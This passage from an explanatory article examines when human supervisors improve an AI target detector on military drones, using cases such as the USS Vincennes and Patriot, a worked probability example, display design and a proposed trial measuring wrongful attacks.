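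A person can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information.

Even a careful supervisor takes time to review an alert, and the drone may lose a lawful target while it waits. If the supervisor rejects correct alerts at the same rate as wrong ones, the army loses targets and the remaining alerts are no more accurate.

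### Which errors a second look can correct

People are most useful when they can draw on information the detector doesn't use. A supervisor can recognise that a vehicle labelled as a tank is harvesting wheat, or that a truck is parked beside a market. Some of the Australian cadets said they paid attention to body language because they thought software would struggle to interpret it.

A supervisor is much less likely to correct an error caused by a poor image. If a vehicle covers only a few pixels, or smoke hides the red cross on an ambulance, the supervisor and the detector have the same poor evidence. If both classify the vehicle as a tank, the supervisor's agreement adds little evidence that the detector is right.

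In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and mistakenly treated them as independent of their own information.

In the earlier detector example, a vehicle that triggers an alert has a 31 percent chance of being military. Suppose the supervisor also thinks it looks military, and is nine times as likely to think this of a military vehicle as of a civilian one. If the supervisor's judgement were independent of the detector's, the chance would rise to 80 percent. If both are responding to the same misleading shape in the picture, it stays close to 31 percent.

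The display affects how much independent evidence a supervisor gets. Patriot's screens showed the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. If the computer wrongly reports a missile, an icon gives the operator little chance to notice the error. A drone's display could instead show the original video, a wider view of the surroundings and a picture from another sensor. It could also prompt the supervisor to identify the object before showing the detector's label, although this takes longer.

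Explaining a machine's answer can increase misplaced trust if the explanation is overly simple or takes a lot of effort to understand, according to research cited by Kahn and colleagues. The most effective designs encouraged people to check the answer for themselves.

### A trial that could settle it

A useful trial would compare people alone, the detector alone, and people working with the detector on the same scenes. None of the military experiments described here does this. The West Point study set the AI's accuracy artificially, and the Australian one used imitation labels, so neither shows how well a real detector would perform alone or how much a person would improve its results.

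Most vehicles in the scenes should be civilian, as on a real road, and some scenes should include people the detector fails to mark. Trained operators should work full shifts with realistic numbers of alerts, video delays and lost links. No operator should see the same scene twice, because they might remember the answer. The researchers should test approval and veto separately, since an unanswered alert leads to an attack only when the system attacks unless the operator vetoes it.

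The researchers should mainly count wrongful attacks, including attacks on military targets that would cause excessive civilian harm. They should also measure the time taken and count missed targets, because a supervisor who rejected everything would cause no wrongful attacks. Each group would need roughly 1,140 scenes without a lawful target to distinguish a wrongful-attack rate of 2 percent from one of 4 percent, and more if each operator judged many scenes.

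If operators using the detector made fewer wrongful attacks than operators alone or the detector alone, that would be a strong reason to require their approval despite the delay. If they did no better than the detector alone, a force would need other protections, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians. If they did worse than operators alone, the force should change the display or remove the detector's suggestions from it.
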